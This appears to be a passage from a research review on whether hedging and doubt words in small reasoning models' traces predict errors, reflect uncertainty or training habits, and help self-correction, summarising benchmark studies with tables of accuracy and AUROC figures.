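The full score adds the model's stated confidence, which the model is asked to give as a percentage after its answer. Both the ratio and the confidence are measured in standard deviations from their means, and the ratio's sign is reversed so that a higher number always means the answer is more likely to be right. If the model's ratios have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the train trace gets +1 for its ratio of 1.5. If the model's stated confidence has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 points, a confidence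 of 95% adds another 1, for a total of 2.

### What the ratio can do for a small model

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (exam questions with up to ten options). Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those led to right answers, compared with about 80% of all traces.

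Two large commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, produced 60% of the hedge-free traces. Their companies release only summaries of the models' reasoning, which can easily leave out a "maybe". Full traces were available for Qwen3-4B, the only small model, and 31 of its 722 (4.3%) had no hedges. Of those 31 traces, 28 (90.3%) led to right answers. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%.

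One of the researchers later examined the 54 hedge-free answers that the grader had marked wrong and concluded that only eight were clear mistakes. The others came from ambiguous questions, faulty answer keys or mismatches in format, such as "false" where the key had "False". They included all three of Qwen3-4B's apparent errors. But nobody examined the hedged answers in the same way, and some of those were presumably misgraded too, so the corrected accuracy of 99.4% for hedge-free answers can't be compared with the accuracy of hedged ones.

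For Qwen3-4B, a trace without hedges is a good sign, but 96% of the traces contain them, so their presence is useless as a warning. The ratio is more helpful because it can rank all the traces. The table shows its AUROC for Qwen3-4B, along with those of other signals. Semantic entropy takes more computation because the model answers each question ten times and software measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

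| Benchmark | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Trace length | Stated confidence | Ratio plus confidence | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.733 | 0.649 | 0.667 | 0.747 | 0.732 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.812 | 0.777 | 0.633 | 0.808 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.802 | 0.667 | 0.639 | 0.768 | 0.707 |

The ratio does better than length and stated confidence on all three benchmarks, and at least as well as semantic entropy with about a tenth of the compute. Adding stated confidence raises the AUROC on BIG-Bench Hard but lowers it on the other two, because this model's stated confidence is a weak signal. Across all seven models, the combined score has the highest average AUROC (0.790), but its lead over length combined with stated confidence (0.775) is not statistically significant.

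These figures seem to conflict with Althoubi's finding that hedges in Qwen3-8B predicted nothing on MATH-500 beyond what length predicted, but the two studies used different measures. Althoubi counted hedges, while the ratio here divides by the number of checks, which removes part of the effect of length. Length was also a much stronger signal in Althoubi's open-ended mathematics than in these multiple-choice tests, so hedges could add less to the prediction. The table doesn't show whether the ratio would predict errors among traces of equal length.

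There are two reasons not to rely too much on the ratio. Pandey and colleagues tested it only on three multiple-choice benchmarks, not on free-form answers or code. Also, for Qwen3-4B, their analysis included only 225 of the 300 MMLU-Pro questions. If the others are missing because the model ran out of tokens or its output could not be parsed, the results leave out some of the failures that matter most to people who run small models.

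The ratio is also sensitive to the choice of words. When Pandey and colleagues multiplied the cutoffs for the two lists by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the average AUROC of the ratio alone varied by 12.6 points. The combined score varied by only 2.5 points, and most of its decline at the extremes came from Qwen3-4B. A prompt that discourages hedging, or a model that writes "let me check" without checking anything, could change the ratio without changing the answers. The researchers acknowledge this problem but did not test how serious it is.

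The study's biggest gap is that it does not control for question difficulty. This matters especially for Qwen3-4B, because the link between doubt and errors nearly disappeared when Nyandwi and colleagues compared its traces on the same mathematics problem. The abstract in the ICML conference program calls *SELFDOUBT* a "failure diagnostic", and the evidence supports that description better than it supports any claim about what the hedges mean.

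### "Wait" in different models

"Wait" is the best-known doubt marker, but it is missing from most lists of hedges. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied it in models derived from Qwen2.5, using 230 questions from AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500. At every paragraph break in a trace, they recorded the probability the model gave to each possible first word of the next paragraph. They averaged these probabilities separately for traces with right and wrong answers.

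| Model (32 billion parameters) | Word | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | "wait" | 15.4% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill | "alternatively" | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| QwQ | "alternatively" | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| s1.1 | "wait" | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| s1.1 | "alternatively" | 10.3% | 18.4% |

Model size made little difference. In the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of R1-Distill, which share the same training data, "wait" and "alternatively" were the two words most strongly associated with wrong answers. "Therefore" was associated with right answers in all three.

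Training mattered more than model size. For QwQ, which was trained partly with reinforcement learning, "wait" was not among the five words most associated with errors. The gap for "wait" was much smaller in s1.1, which was trained on only about 1,000 of R1's traces, than in R1-Distill, which was trained on 800,000 samples. So a result about "wait" in one small model probably applies to larger models in the same family, but may not apply to a model of the same size with different training.

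These comparisons also mix questions of very different difficulty. As in the study of R1 and Claude, some words associated with errors are unrelated to doubt. For example, "in" and "if" are on the list for all three 32B models.

"Wait" can also mark different moments in a trace. Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at successive points and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer at each one. In successful traces, this probability often jumped. Before the jump, "wait" tended to introduce a new idea or an objection ("Wait, but in this case..."). After it, "wait" usually introduced a check of an answer the model had already reached ("Wait, but let me double-check..."). Finding the jump requires knowing the correct answer, so a reader who doesn't know the answer can't use the jump to tell which kind of "wait" a trace contains.

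The researchers also blocked models from producing the words associated with errors, which should have raised accuracy if the words caused those errors. Accuracy instead fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-Distill-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ, though it rose slightly for s1.1, from 70.2% to 71.2%. In the two models with extensive reasoning training, these words seem to be part of how the model recovers from difficulty. But the blocked lists also included ordinary words such as "in" and "if", so the loss can't be attributed to "wait" alone. None of the models in this test was small.

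### Doubt in traces of equal length

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) counts words that suggest a change of direction, including "but", "wait", "however", "alternatively", "not sure" and "hmm". Its four main models have from 32 to about 670 billion parameters. On competition mathematics, R1-Distill-32B's traces contained an average of 95 of these words when the answer was right and 352 when it was wrong. For QwQ-32B, the averages were 182 and 269. Longer traces usually contain more doubt markers, so a comparison between traces of similar length would be fairer.

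Much of this difference comes from length, so the researchers grouped the traces by length and compared right and wrong answers within each group. The traces with right answers still contained fewer of these words in every case except that of the largest model, R1, on mathematics. The comparison leaves out traces that hit the token limit, so endless loops of "wait" can't explain the result.

Traces of similar length can come from questions of very different difficulty. A long trace might be a thorough solution to a laborious but routine problem, or a failed search for an approach to a hard one. The failed search is likely to change direction more often.

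Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, went further by controlling for both trace length and the question itself. Six reasoning models, each with at least 20 billion parameters, attempted visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples of colored grids. In a regression that also controlled for which model wrote the trace, traces with wrong answers had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than traces with right ones, or about four more in a trace of 10,000 characters.

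This is good evidence that differences in puzzle difficulty don't fully explain the link between doubt and errors. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the analysis compares models that solved a puzzle with models that did not. A puzzle that is easy for most models can still be hard for one, and that model might both hedge more and fail. Ruling this out would take repeated attempts by the same model at each puzzle.

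The result also did not hold for another kind of task. On problems about the relations between several items, repetition rather than hedging distinguished the wrong traces. Their share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of correct traces after the same adjustments. Each model made only five to eight errors on these problems, so the difference between the tasks is uncertain, but Wang's results suggest that a model does not always produce words of doubt when its reasoning goes wrong.

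In these two studies, the larger models' wrong traces contained more words of doubt than their correct ones, even at equal length, whereas Althoubi found no such effect in Qwen3-8B. Model size may explain the difference, but the studies also used different tasks, word lists and statistical methods. There is too little evidence from small models to choose between these explanations.

### Hesitation as a cue to call a larger model

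People who run a small model often have access to a larger one that is slower or costs money to use. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use hesitation in the small model's trace to decide when the larger one should take over. They tested two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and paired each with a model of 30 or 32 billion parameters.

To find suitable phrases, the researchers collected 960 traces from the two small models on AIME 2024. A larger model picked out the steps where the reasoning hesitated or stalled, and the researchers selected phrases that were common in those steps. The final list includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "maybe", "not sure" and "unless I'm wrong". The larger model takes over only after the small model has produced such phrases in three steps in a row. It writes the next step, and the small model continues from there.

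The larger model also writes the first 20 steps of every solution, because small models often choose a poor approach at the start, and it rewrites any step where the token probabilities suggest that the small model is overconfident.

Hesitation triggered a call in only 4.7% of steps, but with the settings for the 1.5B model, these calls raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 29.6%. The other two forms of help were in place both with and without these calls.

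That gain shows that a larger model can help a lot by writing a few steps when the smaller model hesitates repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that hesitation identifies the right moments, because the larger model is better at mathematics and its steps might have helped almost anywhere. A fairer test would compare the hesitation rule with calling the larger model at random points for the same 4.7% of steps. Zhao and colleagues also took their hesitation phrases from traces on the benchmark they used for this test, which could make the rule look better than it would on new problems.

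Requiring three hesitant steps in a row also changes what the signal means. A single "wait" can introduce a useful correction or a routine check, but several consecutive steps of "alternatively", "perhaps" and "wait" suggest that the model has run out of approaches. In one example, a small model working on a geometry problem tries coordinates, ratios and a theorem about circles, and keeps returning to that theorem without making progress. Its hesitation is a fairly direct sign that it is stuck, whether or not it has any sense of its own uncertainty.

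The trigger for excessive confidence instead treats high confidence as a sign of error. It activates when more than 85% of the tokens in a step each had a probability above about 95%. Zhao and colleagues found such steps in 88 of 93 small-model traces that contained a clear mistake (94.6%), and they contrast this with the 38.1% of all steps that meet the same condition. But the first figure is a share of traces and the second a share of steps. If 38% of steps meet the condition, almost any trace with ten or more steps will contain at least one, so the contrast is much weaker evidence than it looks. The better evidence is that accuracy dropped significantly when they turned the trigger off.

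Their examples show that small models can make decisive mistakes with no sign of doubt. In one, the model was close to solving a long geometry problem when it calculated the square of 1000√14 as 1,400,000 instead of 14,000,000. The step contains no "wait" or "maybe", so a system that checked only for hesitation would have missed the error.

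## Is the doubt a sign of uncertainty, of a hard question or of training?

A model might write "maybe I'm wrong" because its current attempt is going badly and its internal state reflects that, because the question is hard, or because its training text contained many such phrases. These explanations can all be partly right, but they make different predictions.

If doubt reflects uncertainty about the attempt, those that express doubt should be wrong more often than other attempts at the same question. If it reflects the difficulty of the question, it should predict errors across questions but not among attempts at the same one. If it is a habit from training, the amount of doubt should change sharply with the training text, even when the model's confidence in its answers stays about the same.

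Uncertainty and question difficulty overlap as explanations for doubt. If a model hedges in every attempt at a question it usually gets wrong, the hedging reflects a real kind of uncertainty. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question can't detect it, because both contain the same hedging. A null result in that comparison is evidence only against the idea that doubt distinguishes wrong attempts from right ones.

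### Training sets the amount of doubt

Nyandwi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on small models. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, seven of which also accept images. Eight of the 15 have had reasoning training, and the rest, mostly ordinary instruction-tuned models, serve as a comparison. GPT-4o labeled each trace for nine behaviours, including expressing doubt and correcting an earlier step. The table shows how many traces expressed doubt.

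| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 25.0% | 3.9% |
| MATH-500 | 43.5% | 8.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8% | 10.2% |
| VisualPuzzles | 85.1% | 27.5% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 51.6% | 7.2% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 68.9% | 10.6% |

Doubt is three to seven times as common in the reasoning models as in the other models. Both groups answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The number of mistakes can't explain it either, because on MMLU-Pro the two groups were right almost equally often (51.4% and 51.5%), but the reasoning models expressed doubt five times as often. Trace length explains only part of the gap. When the researchers sorted the text models' traces into five bins by length, the reasoning models still expressed doubt more often in every bin except the shortest.

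Models can learn to express doubt through imitation alone. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two early versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, that share a base model and have had no reinforcement learning. The version trained on reasoning traces expressed doubt in 33.1% of its answers on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.0% for the version trained on ordinary answers.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training changes a model's confidence or only its wording. The study compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions fine-tuned on R1's traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. Two other measures estimated internal confidence from the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. One treats each step separately, and the other also carries over confidence from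 earlier steps. These are the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions.

| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence, each step | Confidence, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.584 | 0.822 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.841 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.888 |

Both models sounded much less sure after the training, but internal confidence rose in three of the four comparisons. So most of the added doubt doesn't reflect lower confidence, at least as these measures define it.

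A model that doubts too much overall could still doubt most where it is least confident. Averaged over models that include some larger than 9 billion parameters, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence at each step was 0.445 for the first measure and 0.210 for the second. It was 0.163 for a third measure, which restarts the model from the same point ten times and counts how often it writes a consistent step. So the wording carries some information about confidence. But the 0.445 correlation is probably inflated, because hesitant words tend to appear where the next token is hard to predict, and the first measure is calculated from the model's next-token predictions.

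Some training examples can also make a model express more doubt. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), some of the training traces contained objections to an answer that the researchers had supplied ("wait, the ground truth says X"). A student model trained without such traces averaged 2.12 expressions of uncertainty per response, while its teacher and a student trained on the unfiltered traces each averaged more than four. All three models still expressed more uncertainty when they were wrong.

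Much simpler models also pick up hedging as a convention. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) compares English and Japanese models with one trained on Classical Chinese, which is rich in polite formulas such as "this foolish minister does not know". None expressed significantly more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The English model GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, assigned much lower probability to fabricated history but didn't hedge more about it. These aren't reasoning models, so the result mainly shows that learning to predict text doesn't by itself connect words of doubt to the model's knowledge.

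Reasoning training may create part of that connection. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding this pattern to the activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning-trained version, makes that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations doesn't. Training seems to have linked backtracking to something the base model already represented, rather than just teaching it to copy phrases. The experiment doesn't show whether the pattern represents uncertainty.

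### Doubt follows the question more than the attempt

The overall lift of doubt in the text models was −13.9 points. Calculated separately, it was −14.5 points for the reasoning models and −24.4 for the comparison models, so doubt is a weaker warning in the models that express it more often.

Nyandwi and colleagues examined self-correction as well as doubt in their within-question comparison, which used eight traces per problem from Qwen3-4B. The table shows the differences in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

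| Behaviour | Reasoning version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt | +0.6 (−2.1 to +3.4) | −9.4 (−16.8 to −2.8) |
| Self-correction | +26.7 (+20.3 to +33.4) | +7.8 (+3.5 to +12.1) |

Doubt is a mild warning only in the instruction-tuned version, and that doesn't seem to hold for ordinary models in general. In 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that accept images, the difference for doubt was close to zero both with and without reasoning training.

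The null result for the reasoning version is less conclusive than its narrow interval suggests. In a related analysis, about 88% of that version's traces reached the right answer, so the model probably solved many of the problems eight times out of eight. Those problems contribute a difference of zero no matter which traces contain doubt. The label also records only whether a trace expresses doubt, so one "maybe" counts the same as fifty. Counting doubt markers only in problems with both right and wrong answers might show a link that this test missed. Still, the test found a large difference for self-correction, so it should have found a similar one for doubt if there were one.

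The null result is compatible with Pandey and colleagues' finding that the ratio of hedges to checks predicts Qwen3-4B's errors quite well, because they compared traces for different questions. Differences in question difficulty most likely explain why the results differ, though the two studies also used different benchmarks and measures.

Doubt can also appear at the wrong point within a trace. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to find passages where a model questioned its work although no error had come to light. The reasoning was wrong in 37.3% of these cases for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 20.5% for Qwen3-8B, so most of these doubts interrupted correct reasoning. The doubts might still identify errors better than chance, but the paper doesn't report how often the reasoning is wrong at a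 random point. If that figure were 5%, Qwen3-8B's doubts would be quite informative, even though only 20.5% were justified.

### Larger models and easier questions

If difficulty causes doubt, more capable models should express less of it on the same questions. Nyandwi and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3 reasoning models that accept images. On MathVista, the share of traces with doubt rose from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 77.7% at 4 billion, but was down to 43.7% at 32 billion. Accuracy was 72.0% at 2 billion and 83.3% at 32 billion.

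The text-only Qwen3 models fit the idea less well. The table shows their results on MATH-500.

| Parameters | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with doubt | 67.1% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 53.4% | 59.7% | 29.4% |
| Accuracy | 52.6% | 71.4% | 90.6% | 85.1% | 92.3% | 89.4% |

Accuracy rose by 21 points between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, but doubt didn't fall. Doubt halved at 32 billion, although that model was slightly less accurate than the 14B one. A difference in training could explain the drop. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the 32B model went through reinforcement learning, while the smaller ones learned by distillation.

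The ordinary Qwen2.5 models in the same experiment show that difficulty isn't enough to produce doubt. The smallest solved only 20.3% of the problems but expressed doubt in 1.4% of its answers. Apparently, a model first has to learn to express doubt, and harder questions can then make it do so more often.

### Does the habit help the model?

Even if doubt is a poor warning for the reader, it could still help the model by leading to corrections. Nyandwi and colleagues measured this with a recovery rate, the share of traces with at least one detected failure, such as an invalid step, that still end in the right answer. Reasoning models recovered more often than the comparison models on MATH-500 (40.8% vs. 17.8%), MMLU-Pro (16.8% vs. 6.3%) and VisualPuzzles (23.0% vs. 8.4%). The rates were about equal on MathVista and MMMU, and on LogiQA2 the reasoning models recovered less often (11.1% vs.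 24.5%).

Among all traces with a failure, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without one. This suggests that revising a step helps, while doubt that leads to no revision may contribute little. Traces where doubt leads to a revision and traces where it doesn't could then cancel out in the within-question comparison, but the study doesn't separate them.

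However, the recovery rate counts every lucky guess, a right answer with wrong reasoning, as a recovery, because lucky guesses are one of the seven types of failure. On MATH-500, 7.9% of the reasoning models' traces were lucky guesses, and the published rates imply that only about 12% were recoveries of any kind. Roughly two thirds of the recoveries may therefore be right answers that the reasoning doesn't support. On LogiQA2, the same calculation gives about nine in ten for the comparison models, so their apparent advantage there comes mostly from lucky guesses.

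Nyandwi and colleagues also tried changing the amount of doubt directly. They told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, note any confusion before continuing and add caveats even when fairly confident.

| Benchmark | Traces with doubt: normal prompt | Doubt prompt | Accuracy: normal prompt | Doubt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 55.0% | 97.6% | 84.8% | 80.2% |
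| MMLU-Pro (mathematics) | 60.2% | 94.4% | 58.4% | 46.3% |
| GPQA | 73.7% | 99.3% | 49.1% | 45.6% |

When the prompt required doubt, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 12.1 points, though the drop on GPQA isn't statistically significant. The model could add doubt to nearly every trace on request, so a reader who asked for caution learns almost nothing from seeing doubt in a trace. The experiment doesn't show that spontaneous doubt is harmful, because the prompt required the model to express doubt whether or not there was anything to doubt.

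A second prompt asked the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, apply the relevant knowledge and recognize missing information. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on MATH-500 and 3.6 on MMLU-Pro, but did not clearly change on GPQA. Less doubt can't explain the gain on MMLU-Pro, where 62.2% of traces still expressed doubt.

Removing expressions of doubt can also lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues told models to solve problems without expressing any doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 50.0% to 30.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the base version of Qwen3-8B. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the first drop is from 15 solved problems to 9, but accuracy fell for all five models they tested, which ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade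 the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* also links weaker reasoning to training that suppresses expressed uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues conclude that doubt is a "linguistic habit" that makes recovery possible. That would explain why doubt can be useful without being accurate. A model that checks its work too often will catch some errors that a model without the habit would miss, though most of its checks will find nothing wrong.

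### A judge that knew the answers

Nyandwi and colleagues say a trace shows "confidence calibration" if it is cautious when its reasoning is weak and confident when its reasoning is strong. Unlike calibration in the usual statistical sense, this is a judgment about a single trace. Text-model traces that GPT-4o labeled as calibrated were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. The researchers argue that training should reward this property instead of visible hesitation.

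But GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it assigned the labels. By the definition, a trace that hedges when its reasoning is weak should count as calibrated even if its answer is wrong. Yet GPT-4o labeled 84.7% of the right traces as calibrated and only 0.6% of the wrong ones (fewer than 20 of about 3,150), even though doubt appeared in 30.8% of the wrong traces. GPT-4o seems to have treated a wrong answer as evidence of poor calibration. If so, the label partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict.

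GPT-4o labeled 95.9% of traces with sound reasoning as calibrated, but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, so the label doesn't simply reflect whether the answer was right. However, GPT-4o assigned all of these labels together, so a poor impression of the reasoning could have affected each of them.

A probe on Qwen3-4B's activations could also predict the label among right answers alone, with an AUROC of 0.771 for the reasoning version, so the label must correspond to some real property of those traces. The researchers couldn't run the same test on wrong answers because almost none had the label.

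The other checks don't address this problem. Three other AI judges agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, and a manual review of 120 traces agreed with 95.1% of its decisions, but agreement can't reveal a bias that comes from all of them having the answer. The ranking of behaviours also held when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random, but having the answer produces errors in one direction, which random flips don't imitate. The within-question comparison (+30.5 points for the reasoning version) removes the effect of difficulty but uses labels from the same judge, which had the answer.

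The figure of +79.6 is weak evidence of how well a reader who doesn't know the answer could spot errors by judging whether a trace's confidence seems justified. Repeating the labeling with the answers hidden would test this.

Access to the answer is less likely to have biased GPT-4o's labels for doubt, because doubt is visible in the words. If it had made GPT-4o more likely to find doubt in wrong traces, the lift would be more negative, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B showed no negative difference within questions. The result for self-correction is less certain, because access to the answer may have made GPT-4o more likely to label a change as a correction when it led to the right answer.

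### Learning the form before the skill

Very small models can learn to sound reflective while getting worse at reasoning. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine ordinary models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 of R1's mathematics traces. After only 8,000 traces, the share of the Qwen2.5 models' responses containing language of reconsidering or rechecking, such as "reconsider" and "double-check", rose from below 5% to about 75%. This measure covers more than words of doubt.

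Accuracy fell at the same time. On three mathematics benchmarks, Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. More training data reversed the loss in the larger models. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded its original accuracy after 16,000 traces and Qwen2.5-1.5B after 32,000, but Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B had not recovered after 220,000.

Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to errors that accumulate over longer responses. To test this, they used arithmetic problems that require no choice of strategy. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's responses grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, and its accuracy fell by 30%. The test shows that knowledge and problem interpretation aren't the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the fine-tuning also changed the way the model calculates.

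One example shows that reflective language can fail to correct an error. Before the fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a long sum as 11,440. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, it calculated 11,250 + 50 as 11,290 and expressed no doubt about the result. It then wrote "wait" repeatedly over a later step, 11,370 + 60, which it eventually got right. Each time it redid the whole sum, it repeated the original error, once followed by the word "Correct". It also tried adding the numbers in a different order, got another wrong total and dismissed the disagreement. Its final answer was 11,430.

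A version trained on 64,000 traces also rechecked its work many times, but it calculated correctly and reached the right answer. The two traces look similar in style, so the amount of self-checking is no good reason to trust one more than the other.

### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Some rechecking may have a more specific cause. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads the question and tends to keep rechecking when its reasoning leads to a different answer. They tested models of 14, 32 and 671 billion parameters, none of them small. To find the guess, they closed the "think" section at once and made the model answer without reasoning, 64 times per question. They then measured how far these guesses were from the answer the model gave after reasoning.

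For each model and task, they compared the half of the questions with the larger conflict to the half with the smaller conflict. In the main results, which cover letter counting, logic and competition mathematics, traces were 21% to 43% longer when the conflict was larger. The models took about equally long to reach their first answer, which suggests that the questions were similarly difficult. The extra text came after the first answer, along with more words such as "wait".

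Two experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B support a causal link. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached an answer in its trace. The remaining reasoning shrank by 31% to 54%, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. In the other, they changed the guess by fine-tuning the model on statements of a right or wrong answer to a letter-counting question. Compared with training on statements about other questions, training on wrong statements lengthened the average response from 356 to 455 tokens, and training on right ones shortened it from 601 to 412. The second experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the guess while keeping the question the same, but it covers only one simple task.

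Doubt of this kind reflects a real conflict between the model's guess and its reasoned answer, but it is a poor sign of error because the guess is usually worse. On AIME 2024, R1's guesses were right 3.3% of the time and its reasoned answers 76.7%. R1 repeatedly counted three Rs in "strawberry", but its reasoning kept returning to the objection that it had always thought there were two.

If small models work in the same way, this could help explain why doubt in Qwen3-4B doesn't distinguish wrong attempts from right ones. The guess depends on the question, so it would prompt rechecking in both. This could also explain why so many of the doubts that Kim and colleagues examined interrupted correct reasoning.

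Nyandwi and colleagues publish a trace from Qwen3-4B that looks like such a conflict. The problem asks for the smallest integer at which a function has a real value. The model correctly derives 1, then writes that "the correct answer is x = 3", although the question supplies no answer. It writes a question about why 1 isn't acceptable, suggests that the problem may contain a mistake, and finally answers 3. Nobody has tested whether the 3 began as a first guess, but the model expressed doubt about a correct derivation and then abandoned it.

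## Does self-questioning repair mistakes?

Rechecking rarely repairs mistakes in small reasoning models. Most rechecks leave the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. A recheck can also do harm, as when Qwen3-4B changed its correct answer of 1 to the wrong answer 3. Still, the few rechecks that correct a wrong answer can raise accuracy by a few points.

The benefit also depends on how good the first answers are. Suppose a fraction a of them are right, and rechecking fixes a fraction f of the wrong ones and spoils a fraction b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

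(1 − a) · f − a · b

Suppose a model gets 80% of its first answers right, then fixes 10% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones. Its accuracy rises by only 0.4 percentage points (2 gained minus 1.6 lost), even though it fixes wrong answers at five times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured these changes in eight reasoning models, five of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five mathematics benchmarks. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and listed every line that stated an answer to the problem. It could take a trivial last step, such as simplifying a fraction, but could not solve anything itself. A program marked each of these candidate answers as right or wrong. People checked 426 candidates and found that about 94% were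 extracted correctly.

More than 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table shows the five small models' average results across the benchmarks.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
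|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 5,061 | 894 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 6,149 | 1,259 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 7,900 | 2,633 |

The text after the first answer made up 15% to 29% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.5 points. That gain is small for so many tokens, but it isn't negligible. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 18.8% to 15.3%, a reduction of nearly a fifth.

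Some of this gain may come from how the answers were recorded. The small models gained 2.6 to 7.6 points on MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench, but on AIME and AMC, another American competition, the change ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.9. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while many MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench answers are expressions, which gpt-oss-120b could more easily have recorded in the wrong form. If it did, some correct first answers counted as wrong.

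Another experiment suggests that at least part of the gain is real. Kang and colleagues trained a 1.7B model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This shortened the output by 30% and lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, with losses of 4 to 6 points on AIME. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model at a line that only looked like an answer, so the drop in accuracy could overstate the value of the later checks.

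All of these results are for mathematics. Ballon and colleagues found a rise in accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but it includes any gain from reasoning the model does before it has an answer to check, so we can't tell from it whether the results hold outside mathematics.

### Can models learn to make repairs?

Kang and colleagues also tested whether training on more rechecking teaches a model to fix its mistakes. They made six versions of a set of correct traces, cutting them off after the first candidate answer in one version, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from changes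 made after the first answer.

Training on examples of successful repairs didn't help either. The researchers varied the share of training traces that contained a repair from 0% to 100%, but the next candidate after a wrong one was always right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning also did little for repair in another 7B model, MiroMind-M1. It improved first answers by 7.7 points but increased the gain from later checks by only 0.1.

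Larger models have the same weakness. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, studied the checks that DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and QwQ (32 billion) make after answering a mathematics problem. An automatic grader counted only five of R1's wrong answers as repaired, and in all five cases the model had changed only the format. QwQ's checks fixed no wrong answers and made three right ones wrong. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning, so they were unlikely to expose a mistake in it.

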